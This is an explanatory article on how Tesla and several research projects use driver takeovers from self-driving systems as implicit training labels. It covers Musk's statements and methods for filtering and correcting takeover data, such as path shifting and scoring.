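Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in an April 2019 interview, Fridman's *Elon Musk*, that a customer's takeover from Autopilot triggers a check of whether the driver took over for convenience or because Autopilot wasn't working properly. Tesla uses the drives without interventions, which Musk called "the right ones", to find the best path through an intersection. Musk made two of the claims behind the implicit label, that takeovers can reveal errors and that uncorrected driving is good enough to learn from.

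Musk then suggested that Tesla should "view all input as error". The interviewer, Lex Fridman, objected that a driver might want to leave the motorway. Musk replied that a new feature, which changed lanes and took exits by itself, would make most such takeovers unnecessary. The feature would remove many takeovers for route choice, but not those for comfort or courtesy.

In the same interview, Fridman described an MIT study of about 18,900 Autopilot disengagements, which found that drivers were generally watching the road and able to take over in time. The result is encouraging for the takeovers that happened, but it doesn't cover errors that drivers missed.

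Later that month, at an event for investors, Musk indicated that Tesla's network learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). On Tesla's earnings call for the first quarter of 2020, he said that drivers were in effect labelling intersections through their actions, according to the news site Electrek. At the time, Tesla's traffic-light feature needed the driver's confirmation to continue through a green light. This confirmation is a clearer label than the absence of a takeover, because the driver has to respond to a particular situation.

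These statements describe a plan for using the data and are not evidence that the labels are accurate. They leave out how Tesla separates takeovers made for convenience from those prompted by an error, how many takeovers fall into each group, and how much training on them improved the cars.

### Driving policies trained on takeovers

Several recent projects avoid the problem of human motives by using an automatic expert. In *TakeAD* (2025), an expert policy runs in the background while the learner drives in simulation, and takes over when preset conditions are met. The learner then trains with DAgger and preference optimisation. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trains a driving VLA on data from before and during expert takeovers, then trains it further in reconstructions of the same scenes.

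*RoG-DAgger* (2026) has its expert take over close to the last moment at which it can still prevent an accident. It then keeps a sample if any of these conditions holds:

- The learner's and the expert's target speeds differ by more than 0.5 metres per second.
- The car is going more than 10% faster than its target speed.
- The steering differs by at least 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

It also removes events in which the car barely moved, and keeps frames before a collision only if the camera could see the other party. The visibility rule would be useful for human takeovers too, since a policy cannot learn to react to what its sensors did not record. But an automatic expert never takes over for reasons unrelated to the policy's driving, as a customer might to stop for coffee, so success with these data does not show that the same filters would work on customers' takeovers.

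*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) used a human supervisor and a real vehicle. Takeovers became rarer between 10,000 and 40,000 training steps, then rose at around 50,000 when the team added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the car could complete its route alone. The temporary rise shows that a harder task can increase the takeover rate while the policy is still improving.

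*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of fleet data. It used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each with 30 seconds of driving before and after the takeover. About 36% of the raw takeovers involved navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacle avoidance. The team removed segments with missing sensor data or gaps in the recorded path, regardless of why the driver had taken over.

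Ren and colleagues expected some takeovers to be late and others unnecessary, so they built alternatives to what had happened. To correct for lateness, they moved the driver's response earlier in steps of half a second. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the path with the response moved forward by Δ seconds is

p(s + Δ) − p(Δ).

If the driver took control three seconds from now, shifting the correction two seconds earlier would start it after one second. The team kept a shifted path only if its starting speed was within 5 metres per second of the car's current speed and its heading was within 30 degrees of the car's. Some shifted paths still left the road because the driver's steering had suited a different position. The team therefore also included the policy's own plans and random variations of them as alternatives, which could be better if the driver had no need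 to intervene.

A neural network learned to score these paths. On normal driving and driving after a takeover, it learned to prefer the path closest to the recorded one. In the six seconds before a takeover, this preference had only a tenth of the weight, and a second loss lowered the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives:

log(1 + exp(s_recorded − s_alternatives)).

Here s_alternatives is a kind of average of the alternatives' scores. The loss is 0.69 if the recorded path's score equals s_alternatives, and 0.13 if the recorded path scores 2 points lower.

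This can help with both kinds of imperfect takeover. The recorded path in the six-second window combines the car's driving with the human's correction. A path that corrects earlier should score higher than the recorded one if the takeover was late, and the policy's original plan should score higher if the takeover was unnecessary. The team replaced the recorded path only within that window, and only when an alternative scored more than 0.1 higher. It then used the revised data to train the part of the policy that plans the car's path.

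In simulated scenes reconstructed from real driving, the deployed policy succeeded 70.87% of the time. Directly imitating the recorded driving raised this to 75.30%, and revising the paths raised it to 81.60%. Takeover logs were therefore useful even without correction, but revising the paths more than doubled the gain. These totals do not show how much of the improvement came from correcting late takeovers and how much from ignoring unnecessary ones.

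The method still relies on two parts of the implicit label, treating the human's driving after a takeover as a good example and normal autonomous driving as acceptable.
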